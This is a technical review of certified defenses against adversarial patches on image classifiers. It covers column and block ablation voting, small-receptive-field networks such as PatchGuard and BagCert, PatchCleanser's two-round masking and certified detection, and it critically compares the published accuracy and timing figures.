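The formula assumes that starting positions are at least one stride apart, which can fail where the right edge of the image joins the left. The positions 0, 10, …, 220 give 23 columns. If columns wrap around the edge, as Salman and colleagues define them, the last starting position is only 4 pixels from the first. A 32-pixel patch at the left edge then touches six columns, those starting at 210, 220, 0, 10, 20 and 30. With a hit count of six, certified accuracy for 2% patches would be 31.4%, which is what the same votes give for 3% patches. The published 36.9% is sound if the vote left out the column starting at 220 or cut it off at the edge.

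A defender can avoid the problem by choosing a stride that divides 224. For example, 17-pixel columns every 8 pixels give 28 ablations, and a 32-pixel patch touches at most six of them, or 21%.

### Why blocks did not catch up

Strides and dropped tokens also made square blocks practical on ImageNet, where a full set has 50,176 ablations. Salman and colleagues tried block sizes from 55 to 115 pixels with strides of 7, 10 and 14, and blocks did up to 5 points worse than columns. To check whether the strides caused this gap, they ran 75-pixel blocks with every stride from 1 to 20. Even at stride 1, which uses the full set, blocks did no better than columns.

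Since a patch touches about the same share of the ablations in both cases, the votes themselves must be worse. One likely reason is that more of the blocks wrap around the edges of the image. Only 150 of the 224 starting positions in each direction keep a 75-pixel block in one piece, so about 55% of blocks are split into two or four fragments on opposite sides of the image, compared with only 8% of 19-pixel columns. The fragments lie along the edges and in the corners, where photographs often show only background.

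Removing a square and keeping everything around it would work even worse. Li and colleagues estimate that if each ablation removes a square of about 200 pixels a side, a 32-pixel patch can affect about 40% of the ablations. The winning class would then need a lead of more than 80% of the votes.

Block ablation is also slower than the published comparison suggests. Salman and colleagues report that ViT-S with 75-pixel blocks and a stride of 10 is only 2.8 times slower than an ordinary ResNet-50. But the stride applies in both directions, which leaves 23 × 23 = 529 blocks. At the speed they measured for one ablation, 529 blocks would take about 44 seconds for 1,024 images, or 65 times as long as the ResNet-50. The factor of 2.8 matches the time for 23 blocks, so they seem to have counted blocks in only one direction.

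## Later gains from training, attention and vote counting

The column certificate holds for any base classifier, so a defender can retrain or rebuild the network without a new proof. In 2022, two groups made vision transformers better at recognizing objects from narrow columns, and one of them also rearranged the attention layers to save time. Other researchers improved the vote count, because the 2H rule rejects some images whose label no patch could change.

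### Learning to reconstruct the missing parts

Salman and colleagues trained networks that could already label whole photographs to label columns. Chen and colleagues also trained their model, ECViT, to predict what the image contains outside the visible area. A narrow column shows too little to predict the whole picture, so training starts with a large visible area and shrinks it in three stages.

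| Stage | What the network receives | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 60% of the image | The whole image |
| 2 | A band covering 30% | The surrounding 60%, including the band |
| 3 | One column of the final width | The surrounding 30%, including the column |

In the best version, an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and restore images) first assigns each square of the intact picture a code from a fixed vocabulary. ECViT learns to predict these codes, rather than pixels, at the same time as it learns the image's class label. Chen and colleagues argue that this teaches it to combine local detail with the meaning of the whole scene. For example, a network that can predict a wheel next to the visible part of a car door has probably recognized the car.

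ECViT-B, which is built on ViT-B, used 37-pixel columns and certified 41.7% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image. PatchGuard, the best earlier defense Chen and colleagues list, certified 26.0%, and an ordinary ViT-B that they trained on columns certified 31.9%.

The gain of almost 10 points over the ordinary ViT-B probably overstates the benefit, because that baseline is weak. Salman and colleagues' ViT-B had certified 38.2% with columns of the same width, and the gain over that model is 3.5 points. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional network of similar size certified 36.7%, although their ViT-B clearly beat that network on CIFAR-10. The smaller ECViT-S gained only 1.7 points over their ordinary ViT-S. With 19-pixel columns, ECViT-S certified 28.9%, less than the 31.6% that Salman and colleagues got from a ViT-S without reconstruction training.

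The evidence for training in stages is better. With total training time held constant, ECViT-B certified 38.8% after the first reconstruction stage alone, 40.7% after two and 41.7% after all three. Chen and colleagues did not report results for ECViT without reconstruction, so the contribution of the first stage is unknown.

On CIFAR-10, ECViT-B certified 76.4% of images against 4 by 4 patches, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary ViT-B. The ECViT paper also lists 56.2% for the original column defense, but for 5 by 5 patches, which are harder to certify.

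Li and colleagues used a simpler method in *ViP*. They kept Salman and colleagues' defense and training settings but started from a masked autoencoder. In this kind of pretraining, which He and colleagues introduced in 2021, the main network receives a random quarter of the image's squares, and a small second network uses its output to reconstruct the pixels of the other squares, without labels. The main network therefore learns to process incomplete images before it receives any columns. But the visible squares are scattered across the image, so this task resembles column voting less than ECViT's last stage does.

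With 19-pixel columns, this change raised certified accuracy against 32 by 32 patches from 38.3% to 40.3% and clean accuracy from 69.3% to 70.4%. The next table compares the methods at a width of 37 pixels.

| ViT-B with 37-pixel columns | Clean accuracy | Certified, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, ordinary training | 74.7% | 31.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% |
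| Li and colleagues, masked autoencoder | 75.8% | 40.4% |

The 2-point gain may have little to do with columns. When Li and colleagues tested both kinds of network on whole images, the masked autoencoder was also about 2 points more accurate, at 83.7% against 81.9%. A generally better network would probably classify columns better too.

Longer training and a larger network also helped. Doubling the training on columns from 30 to 60 epochs raised certified accuracy at a width of 19 pixels from 40.3% to 41.4%, almost as high as ECViT's best result. A larger masked autoencoder certified 45.4% with every fifth column, compared with 39.6% for the ViT-B version at the same stride. Network size therefore mattered more than the change of pretraining.

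### Attention within a single band

In an ordinary vision transformer, each of the 196 tokens can attend to all the others, so one pass can classify only one ablation. ECViT divides the image into vertical bands, each as wide as one column ablation, and lets a token attend only to tokens in its own band, so one pass gives a separate vote for every band. The defender shifts the bands by one pixel and repeats until there is a vote for each of the 224 column positions. With 19-pixel columns, about 12 bands fit side by side, so 19 passes are enough.

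The certificate still holds because each vote depends only on the pixels in its own band. Attention is the only operation in the layers that moves information between tokens, and here it is limited to tokens in the same band. Each band also needs its own copy of the extra token that gathers information for the final label, because a shared copy would let a patch influence every vote. Where a square extends beyond the band, the pixels outside must be zero, as they are when the defender drops tokens. A patch can then affect m + b − 1 votes, as before.

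Chen and colleagues timed the full vote for 1,024 ImageNet pictures on NVIDIA V100 cards, including preparing the images. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Column width | ViT-B on full ablated images | ECViT-B | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 136.8 | 16.6 | 8.2 times |
| 25 | 136.8 | 22.7 | 6.0 times |
| 37 | 136.8 | 40.5 | 3.4 times |

Wider bands produce fewer votes per pass and require more shifts, so the most accurate setting is also the slowest. The ViT-B in this comparison processed all the empty squares. Salman and colleagues had already avoided that work by dropping tokens, and band attention processes roughly as many tokens per column as their method. Band attention's advantage over token dropping is therefore probably much smaller than its advantage over the ViT-B in the table.

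### Checking each patch position

In the earlier example of 23 votes for "cat" and 9 for "dog", the 2H rule gave no certificate, although "cat" was safe because the "dog" votes were spread out across the image. If those nine votes had come from neighbouring columns instead, the total would still be 23 to 9, but a patch elsewhere could take eight votes from "cat" and make "dog" win by 17 to 15. The defender therefore has to check the positions one by one. Suppose the patch touches t columns at some position, of which a vote for the winner and r for the rival. After the worst possible attack, the winner has lost a votes and the rival has gained t − r. The winner is safe from that rival at that position if

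lead > t + a − r.

When all the touched votes belong to the winner, a = t and r = 0, so the condition reduces to the 2H rule. When they all belong to a third label, the winner needs only half that lead. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the same count to list the labels that a patch at each position might force.

The check needs no further passes through the network because it uses votes the defender has already collected. For columns, only the patch's horizontal position matters. A 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10 has 28 such positions, so checking each one against nine rival labels takes 252 comparisons.

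It can also recover some of what is lost to rounding when the defender uses a stride. With 19-pixel columns on ImageNet and a stride of 10, the hit count for a 23-pixel patch is 5, but only about one position in ten touches five columns, and the others touch four. The 2H rule requires a lead of more than 10 because of those few positions, even if some of the five columns there never voted for the winner.

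However, the check helps only if the losing votes are spread out. If the patch can cover H neighbouring columns that all vote for the winner, the required lead is still 2H. On ImageNet with a stride of 1, a 32-pixel patch touches 50 neighbouring columns. Those columns overlap heavily, so in many images long runs of them probably vote the same way.

Experiments are consistent with a small benefit from PatchGuard, which checks each position after masking out suspicious votes. In published results on CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 points better than plain column voting against 5 by 5 patches. When Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, their best version gained 0.1 points. The method helped row voting but not column voting.

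### Combining rows, columns and blocks

MajorCert, introduced in 2023, applies the position check to three smoothed classifiers at once. One uses rows, one uses columns and one uses blocks, and the prediction is the label most of them choose. For every patch position, the defender lists the labels each classifier could return after an attack and checks every combination. The defender certifies the image if the original label wins in every combination at every position.

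Suppose all three classifiers predict "cat". Only the column classifier has a certificate. A patch near the top of the image could change the row classifier's label, and a patch in the bottom left corner could change the block classifier's. No single patch can change both labels, so at least two classifiers still predict "cat" after any attack, and the combined prediction is safe.

On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues compared MajorCert with derandomized smoothing in the same setup.

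| | Smoothing, clean | Smoothing, certified | MajorCert, clean | MajorCert, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 patch | 86.6% | 69.6% | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| 5 × 5 patch | 84.2% | 57.1% | 88.1% | 57.8% |

The paper describes the improvement in average certified accuracy as 11 times PatchGuard's, but this compares a gain of 1.1 points with one of 0.1. For 5 by 5 patches, MajorCert's 57.8% is almost the same as the 57.6% Levine and Feizi reported with columns alone. The gain in clean accuracy is larger, though some of it may come from the block classifier, since blocks had higher clean accuracy than columns in Levine and Feizi's tests.

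Geometry limits the benefit of combining row and column classifiers. An attack on the row classifier depends only on the patch's vertical position, and an attack on the column classifier only on its horizontal position. If each classifier has a weak position, the attacker can place the patch where both are weak. The prediction can then survive only if the attacks lead to different labels and the tie rule favours the original label. In nearly all other cases, MajorCert needs either the row or the column classifier to be robust to the patch at every position.

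MajorCert also takes much more computation than a column vote, unlike the position check alone. With every row, column and block of a CIFAR-10 image, MajorCert needs three trained networks and 32 + 32 + 1,024 = 1,088 passes instead of 32. Zhou and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet, where a full set of blocks would be far larger.

### Random crops and recent results

Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, in the 2021 workshop paper *Certified robustness against adversarial patch attacks via randomized cropping*, classify randomly chosen crops of an image separately and take a majority vote. The patch can influence only crops that include some of its pixels, which again bounds the number of votes it can change. They describe the method as particularly effective against patches under realistic transformations such as rotation or stretching, as happens when a camera views a sticker from an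 angle. They also report higher certified accuracy and faster inference than earlier defenses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but this was before vision transformers improved the column vote.

*MRCert* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses voting as a baseline for a defense that masks out the patch. The paper's own voting defense certified 41.2% of ImageNet pictures against 32 by 32 patches, almost the same as the 41.4% it lists for ViP. By these figures, column voting has improved little since 2022, but the comparison omits the 45.4% that Li and colleagues reached with the larger network. PatchCURE, a masking defense in the same experiments, certified 53.4%, and its clean accuracy was about 10 points higher than the voting defense's.

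Voting keeps its advantage on images that already contain an adversarial patch, but few images are guaranteed to stay certified after an attack. With 19-pixel columns and a 32 by 32 pixel patch, the top class on the clean image must lead by more than 200 of the 224 votes to guarantee this. Zhou and colleagues' voting defense gave this guarantee for 12.1% of ImageNet images, and for 30.5% when the patch was 16 pixels wide.

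## Small receptive fields as another route to patch certificates

A convolutional network can produce a vote for every block of an image in a single pass if each of its outputs depends on only a small window of pixels, called the output's receptive field. A patch can influence only the outputs whose receptive fields overlap it, so the counting argument for ablations also works here. Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert, defenses from 2020 and 2021, use such networks and differ mainly in how they combine the outputs.

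### Counting the corrupted outputs

A 3 by 3 convolution computes each value from a 3 by 3 square of inputs, and a second one stacked on it widens the receptive field to 5 by 5. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field grows to 483 by 483 pixels, larger than an ImageNet picture at the usual 224 by 224, so a patch can influence every output of the last convolutional layer. BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge designed in 2019 to make predictions easier to interpret, is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 by 3 convolutions replaced by 1 by 1 convolutions, which don't widen the receptive field. It comes in versions with receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

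Suppose the windows are r pixels wide and start every t pixels. As with strided columns, a patch of side m overlaps at most ⌈(m + r − 1)/t⌉ starting positions horizontally. The same holds vertically, so the patch can corrupt at most

H = ⌈(m + r − 1)/t⌉²

outputs. BagNet-17 has r = 17 and t = 8, which gives 26 × 26 = 676 outputs for an ImageNet picture.

| Patch | Outputs the patch can corrupt | Share of all outputs |
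|---|---|---|
| 23 × 23 (1%) | 5 × 5 = 25 | 3.7% |
| 32 × 32 (2%) | 6 × 6 = 36 | 5.3% |
| 39 × 39 (3%) | 7 × 7 = 49 | 7.2% |

Block ablation with 17-pixel blocks and a stride of 8 has exactly the same hit count as BagNet, but it needs a separate pass for each block. BagNet takes about as long as one ordinary pass because overlapping windows share most of their intermediate results. Block ablation also preserves position, since each block stays in its place in an otherwise empty image, whereas BagNet applies the same convolutional weights to every window, so a window's position has little effect on its classification.

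An ordinary network averages the local features and then applies a linear layer to get the class scores. Applying the linear layer to each feature first gives each window its own score for every class, and averaging these scores gives the same result. A defender can therefore see what each window contributes.

A plain average of these scores is not safe, however small the windows are. If each of the 640 windows outside a 32 by 32 patch favours "cat" over "dog" by 1 point, the attacker needs the other 36 to favour "dog" by about 18 points each, and nothing in the network prevents that. When Xiang and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image, the patches produced extremely large local scores for the wrong class. On ImageNet, the share of outputs that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the images.

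### Limiting each window's contribution

The remedy of Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, is to compress every local score u into tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. In one corrupted window, the attacker can at worst push the right class to −1 and a rival to 1. Let k be the number of outputs a patch can corrupt, and let δ be the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, summed over the unaffected windows only. The prediction has a certificate if

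δ > 2k

for every position of the patch.

The attacker has an advantage because corrupted windows can use the whole range between −1 and 1, while clean windows use little of it. A window that scores 20 for the right class and 0 for the rival adds 0.76 to the lead. A window that scores 5 and 0 adds only 0.13, so offsetting 36 corrupted windows would take about 570 of the 640 clean windows. Clipping more sharply would narrow this gap but remove information. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, limiting BagNet-17's scores to between 0 and 5 lowered its accuracy from 95.9% to 87.9%.

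Xiang and colleagues tested Clipped BagNet with the best settings from its own paper. It certified 7.1% of ImageNet images against 32 by 32 patches, about half as many as column voting, with 49.5% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it certified 9.3% of images against 5 by 5 patches.

### Masking the strongest evidence

PatchGuard removes the region where high scores are most concentrated and leaves high scores elsewhere unchanged. The defender sets negative scores to zero, then handles each class separately. For the class "dog", the defender slides a square mask over the grid of outputs, finds the position where the "dog" scores under the mask have the highest total, and deletes those scores. The total of the remaining "dog" scores is the evidence for "dog". The mask is as large as the largest group of outputs a patch can corrupt, which is 6 by 6 for a 32 by 32 patch. The class with the most remaining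 evidence wins.

To make the classifier predict "dog", an attacker has to put a lot of evidence for it into the corrupted region. The mask removes either that region or another with at least as much evidence for "dog", so the evidence that remains for "dog" can never exceed what the clean image has for it outside the corrupted region.

The attacker can also suppress the right class, by setting its evidence in the corrupted region to zero. The defender's mask then removes the strongest region that is left, so the right class loses two regions. Write E_c(A) for the total evidence for class c in a set A of outputs, and let P be the outputs that a patch at some position can corrupt. The true class y has a certificate if, at every patch position and for every other class c,

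E_y(outside P and outside the mask) ≥ E_c(outside P),

where the mask is the one that removes the most remaining evidence for y.

For example, suppose ten windows in a row each give 3 points to "cat" and 1 to "dog", and a patch can corrupt two neighbouring windows. After the worst attack, "cat" keeps 6 × 3 = 18 points and "dog" has at most 8 × 1 = 8, however high the attacker raises the scores. But if almost all the evidence for "cat" came from four windows, the attack and the mask could together remove all of it.

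Xiang and colleagues therefore trained BagNet in two stages. After ordinary training, they continued for 20 epochs while masking the region with the most evidence for the correct class in each training image, to make the network rely on evidence elsewhere. The second stage almost doubled certified accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives their results, including their own run of the column vote.

| | CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 patch, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, 2% patch, clean | ImageNet, certified |
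|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 84.2% | 9.3% | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| PatchGuard, ordinary training | 82.6% | 31.7% | 54.4% | 13.3% |
| PatchGuard, masked training | 83.9% | 47.3% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Column vote | 83.9% | 56.2% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard on columns | 84.6% | 57.7% | 43.6% | 15.7% |

BagNet did much worse than columns on CIFAR-10, whose images have very little detail. Xiang and colleagues enlarged the images from 32 to 192 pixels a side before giving them to BagNet, so a 17-pixel window covers less than 3 by 3 pixels of the original. But on ImageNette, PatchGuard with BagNet certified 86.7% of images against 2% patches, with 95.0% clean accuracy.

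PatchGuard always masks part of the image's evidence, even when the image is clean. Xiang and colleagues also tried masking only when one region held more than a set share of a class's evidence. With a 60% threshold on ImageNette, the defense almost never masked clean images, but clean accuracy rose by only half a percentage point and certified accuracy fell to 38.7%. An attacker can keep the patch's share of the evidence just below the threshold so that none of it is masked.

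### The mask on column votes

The same procedure works on columns, with a mask covering m + b − 1 neighbouring columns. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example of 23 votes for "cat" and 9 scattered votes for "dog", the patch can remove at most six votes from "cat", and the mask at most six more. "Cat" keeps at least 11 votes, and "dog" has at most 7 outside the corrupted columns. The procedure therefore certifies "cat", although the 2H rule did not.

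The gain in practice was small. On CIFAR-10, masking the votes raised certified accuracy from 56.2% to 56.8%. Replacing each single vote with the network's confidence in each label gave a larger gain, to 57.7%. Levine and Feizi had already reached almost the same figure by letting the classifier abstain on some columns.

### When the patch is larger than the mask

PatchGuard's certificate holds only if the mask covers every output the patch can corrupt. With BagNet, a single uncovered output can break the defense, because its score for the wrong class has no upper limit. A 6 by 6 mask covers patches up to 32 by 32 pixels, so the guarantee disappears at 33 by 33. Salman and colleagues point out that PatchGuard's published results for 1%, 2% and 3% patches come from separate versions of the defense, each with 0% certified accuracy against patches larger than the size it was built for. Column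 voting has no such cutoff, and the same votes certify fewer images as the patch grows.

A defender can choose a larger mask to be safe, but it certifies fewer images against small patches. The drop is modest on ImageNette, where a mask for 3% patches certified 87.1% of images against 1% patches, compared with 89.0% for a mask of the right size. On CIFAR-10, a mask meant for 8 by 8 patches lowered certified accuracy against 2 by 2 patches from 63.8% to 52.8%.

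The mask also has to match the patch's shape, so Xiang and colleagues had to know the shape in advance. When they adjusted the mask for rectangles of about 2,200 pixels, from long and narrow to square, certified accuracy on ImageNet stayed between 11.7% and 15.3%.

### Training for the certificate

BagCert, which Metzen and Yatsura introduced in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, returns to voting but trains the votes for the certificate. Its network resembles BagNet. The last step turns each local score into 1 if it is zero or higher and into 0 otherwise, so a window can vote for several labels or none. The defender adds up the votes. For each patch position and each rival, the certificate requires that

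the winner's lead among the unaffected windows > the number of affected windows.

This is the position-by-position check described earlier for columns, written in terms of the unaffected votes. Clipped BagNet's condition is the same apart from scale, because its scores have a range of 2 instead of 1. Because the affected windows form a rectangle, the defender can quickly compute their totals for all positions from a table of running sums.

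The check helped more here than it does with columns. Using it instead of the 2H rule raised certified accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet. This may be because small windows contain less information than columns, so their errors are more common and more spread out, and few regions vote unanimously for the winner.

Training needs a loss, a number that the network learns to reduce. By the 2H rule, a lead of L votes certifies every patch that touches fewer than L/2 windows. Metzen and Yatsura assume that the number of windows touched is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum R. The share of these cases without a certificate is then

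1 − min(L, 2R)/(2R),

where L is the correct label's lead over its strongest rival. Training rewards a larger lead until it reaches 2R, and no further. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so in computing the direction of each update they replace it with a smooth curve of similar shape. Using the smooth curve for the votes themselves worked badly, and four of five training runs collapsed to guessing.

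The best CIFAR-10 model has 7 by 7 windows and one output per pixel. A 5 by 5 patch touches 11 × 11 = 121 of its 1,024 windows, or 12%, about half the share for the best columns or blocks. The model certified 60% of images against 5 by 5 patches, with 86% clean accuracy, in roughly 4 milliseconds per image. It was trained with 2R set to half the number of windows, so R was 256, the number of windows a 10 by 10 patch touches. It could still certify some images against patches of that size.

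BagCert is also less sensitive to the patch's shape than column voting. A strip 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches at most 30 × 7 = 210 windows, and certified accuracy was at least 40% for every 24-pixel rectangle that Metzen and Yatsura tried. Under the plain 2H rule, BagCert and block ablation achieved nearly identical combinations of clean and certified accuracy, even though their networks and training were quite different. Metzen and Yatsura suggest that both methods are close to the best that this rule allows.

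Metzen and Yatsura wrote that BagCert had the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet. Its 22.9% is below the 26.0% in the final version of PatchGuard, so they were probably comparing BagCert with an earlier version.

The certificate pessimistically assumes that the attacker controls every window the patch touches. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked BagCert with real patches, they could usually change the votes of windows near the patch's centre but found it much harder to change those of windows that contained only its edge. Pixels at the edge of a window have fewer paths to the output. With two stacked convolutions of width 3, the central pixel enters the calculation three times and each outermost pixel only once.

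### The limits of local evidence

Even without a defense, BagNet-17 classifies only 56.5% of ImageNet images correctly, against 76.1% for a ResNet-50. Each of its windows contains 0.6% of the image, while a 19-pixel column contains 8.5%. Averaging many windows can't recover information that depends on how distant parts of an object fit together. Larger windows improve clean accuracy but let a patch affect more outputs. On ImageNette, enlarging the windows from 17 to 33 pixels raised clean accuracy from 95.0% to 96.3% and lowered certified accuracy slightly, from 86.7% to 86.0%.

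Column voting with vision transformers overtook these defenses in 2021, but the idea of restricting what each output can depend on continued in other forms. *DetectorGuard* (2021) uses BagNet with clipping to protect object detectors against patches that hide objects. ECViT's attention within bands is a transformer version of a small receptive field. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) keeps small receptive fields only in the early layers, then masks the resulting features and lets later layers combine evidence from the whole image.

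## Masking the patch out, and certified detection

Unlike column voting, masking defenses hide only a small region of the image. To protect a 224 by 224 picture against a 32 by 32 patch, PatchCleanser normally uses masks that hide 8% of the picture, whereas a 19-pixel column leaves only 8.5% visible. An ordinary classifier can therefore label masked images almost as accurately as whole ones. But a mask removes the attack only if it covers the entire patch. In column voting, a 32-pixel patch misses 174 of the 224 columns wherever it is, while most masked images still contain some of the patch. The attacker may control the predictions on all of these masked images, so a majority vote could easily return the attacker's label.

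### Covering every possible position

Xiang and colleagues built PatchCleanser around a covering set of masks, in which at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. The masks start every s pixels along each axis, so each mask must cover any patch that starts at its first pixel or at one of the next s − 1 pixels. If the patch is p pixels wide, the masks must therefore be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

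The defender first decides how many masks the available computation allows. A 32-pixel patch has 193 possible starting positions along each axis of a 224-pixel image. With six masks per axis, each must cover ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 of these positions, which requires a width of 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels. The masks start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, the last one five pixels early so that it stays inside the image. Six positions along each axis give 36 masks, whose size depends on the assumed patch size.

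### Two rounds of masking

The defender labels the image under each of the 36 masks. If all 36 predictions agree, as they usually do on a clean image, the defender returns that label. Otherwise, the defender tests each mask whose label differs from the most common one. For each test, the defender keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and labels each result. If all these two-mask predictions match the first mask's label, the defender returns that label. If no mask passes, the defender returns the most common label from the first round.

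Suppose the picture shows a cat, and the attacker's patch makes the classifier predict "dog" under 34 of the masks and "fox" under mask B, which misses the patch. Mask A hides the patch, so the classifier predicts "cat" under it. The defender tests A and B by adding a second mask to each. With A in place, the second mask only hides a little more of a clean cat picture, so A passes. With B in place, one of the second masks is A, which hides the patch and changes the prediction from "fox" to "cat", so B fails.

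A clean image has a certificate if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. To prove this, let A again be a mask that covers the patch. Once A is in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so its label is correct whatever second mask the defender adds. A wrong label then has no way through:

- If all first-round predictions agree, they agree with the prediction under A, which is correct.
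- A mask with a wrong label can't pass the second round, because adding A produces the correct label.
- If the most common label were wrong, A would have disagreed with it and passed the test, so the defender would never have fallen back on the most common label.

The proof applies to any classifier, but certifying one image takes 666 masked predictions, one for each of the 36 single masks and 630 pairs of different masks. Labelling a clean image takes only 36 predictions when they all agree, and each one that disagrees can require up to 35 more.

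With a ViT-B, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same network without a defense. With a ResNet, it certified 53.0%. Column voting with a ViT-B had certified about 38%. PatchCleanser runs faster with fewer masks, but the masks must then be larger. In the fastest setting that Xiang and colleagues highlight, clean accuracy fell only to 82.7%, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

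### Placing the masks inside the network

PatchCleanser runs the whole network for every masked prediction. In PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues instead apply the same two rounds of masking to the outputs of the early layers. These layers have small receptive fields and process the unmasked image only once, so only the later layers have to run again for each mask. Masking all the outputs that a patch can corrupt removes the patch's influence completely.

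The masks must hide a larger share of these outputs than they would of the image, because outputs near the patch also depend on it. On BagNet-17's 26 by 26 grid, for instance, a 32-pixel patch can corrupt 6 by 6 outputs. With six masks per direction, each mask would have to be 9 outputs wide and would hide 12% of the grid. Hiding this larger share and restricting the early layers probably both contribute to PatchCURE's lower certified accuracy, which *MRCert* reports as 53.4%.

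### When the mask hides the evidence

PatchCleanser's certificate fails if even one of the 666 predictions is wrong, whereas a vote can tolerate some wrong columns. PatchCleanser is therefore unsuitable for objects that differ only in one small detail, such as traffic signs, unless the classifier has learned to do without that detail. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to GTSRB, a German dataset of 43 classes of signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. A small convolutional network had 97.9% accuracy on unmasked signs. A single mask at the border led to errors on about 3% of signs, but each of the four masks over the centre led to errors on 50 to 59%. With the digits hidden, a limit of 30 looks like one of 50 or 80, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test had a certificate.

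They address this by training the network on images covered with random pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks. Half the time, they draw one mask in the pair from the central 4 by 4 positions. The guarantee still holds because the proof doesn't depend on how the defender trained the classifier.

| | Certified, normal training | Certified, mask-aware training | Clean with defense, normal | Clean with defense, mask-aware |
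|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 1.7% | 53.5% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 60.0% | 96.1% | 93.7% |

The results come from 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and from one training run per setting, but gains of more than 50 points are too large to be chance. However, these gains overstate the advantage over PatchCleanser as its designers use it. Xiang and colleagues fine-tune their classifiers with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images, but the normally trained networks in this comparison were not trained this way. Saxena and colleagues did not test how much of the gain would come from Cutout alone. On ImageNet, better training on hidden regions has brought much smaller improvements. *CertMask* lists 64.9% for the strongest earlier method based on a transformer, less than 3 points above PatchCleanser.

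Saxena and colleagues also tested actual patches. With the normally trained ResNet-50, PatchCleanser lowered accuracy on attacked signs from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the network made so many errors on masked images. With the mask-aware network, PatchCleanser raised accuracy from 80.7% to 85.7%. They optimized the patches against the undefended network, so an attack aimed at the whole defense could do more damage.

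*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends two-round masking to multi-label classifiers, which list every object in a picture instead of choosing one label. The proof still holds if the defender treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. A picture of a dog beside a bicycle could then have a guarantee for "dog" but not for "bicycle", if some pair of masks hides most of the bicycle.

### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

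Certified detection may be enough for systems that can pass a suspicious image to a person or switch to a safe fallback. It guarantees that no attack within the stated limits can produce a wrong label without setting off an alarm. Detection needs only one round of masking, in which the defender labels the unmasked image and every masked one, and raises an alarm if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one. A clean image has a certificate if all its one-mask predictions are correct. If an attack on that image produces a wrong label, the prediction with the patch masked out is still correct, so the two differ and the alarm goes off.

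With 36 masks, this test requires 36 correct predictions, while PatchCleanser requires 666. Those 36 are among the 666, so every image that PatchCleanser certifies also has a detection certificate. With the same classifier and masks, certified accuracy for detection is therefore at least as high as PatchCleanser's. But the guarantee is weaker, because an attacker can trigger the alarm at will. In a driverless car, constant alarms could be as disruptive as wrong labels.

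Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, a detector that McCoyd and colleagues introduced in 2020, using the same masks for both. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against 2% patches. When they tuned it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, its certified accuracy was about the same as PatchCleanser's, at roughly 60%. An attacker could still make it raise alarms at that setting, whereas PatchCleanser has no alarms.

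Papers on detection also define clean accuracy differently, often as the accuracy of the underlying classifier, ignoring alarms. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.5% clean accuracy and 69.3% certified accuracy for the plain one-mask rule on ImageNet, but 16% of the correctly classified clean pictures set off an alarm. Counting these as errors lowers clean accuracy to 69.3%, the same as certified accuracy, because a correctly classified picture avoids an alarm only when all its masked predictions are correct, which is also the condition for a certificate.

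PatchCensor and the detection version of Li and colleagues' ViP use nearly the same rule. They compare the masked predictions with the unmasked prediction instead of the true label, so the defender can run the test on any image. The guarantee covers only attacks that change the predicted label. If the classifier already mistakes a cliff warning for a "no limit" sign, an attacker may be able to keep that wrong label and prevent the alert that the clean image would have triggered. For correctly classified images, the two tests are identical. The published certified accuracies of 69.4% for PatchCensor and 74.6% for ViP must therefore reflect different networks or masks.

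CrossCert instead compares two recovery defenses with each other. Suppose the defender returns the first defense's label and raises an alarm whenever the second disagrees. If the second has a recovery certificate for an image, it gives the right label under any attack, so a wrong label from the first always causes an alarm. If both have certificates, they both return the right label, and the attacker can't cause an alarm. CrossCert's certified detection accuracy on ImageNet was 64.8%.

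### More certificates, more false alarms

The one-mask rule does not certify a picture if even one masked prediction is wrong. HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, certifies such a picture if the network's confidence in every wrong masked prediction is below a threshold τ. To make this safe, HiCert also raises an alarm when a masked prediction agrees with the unmasked one but has confidence below τ.

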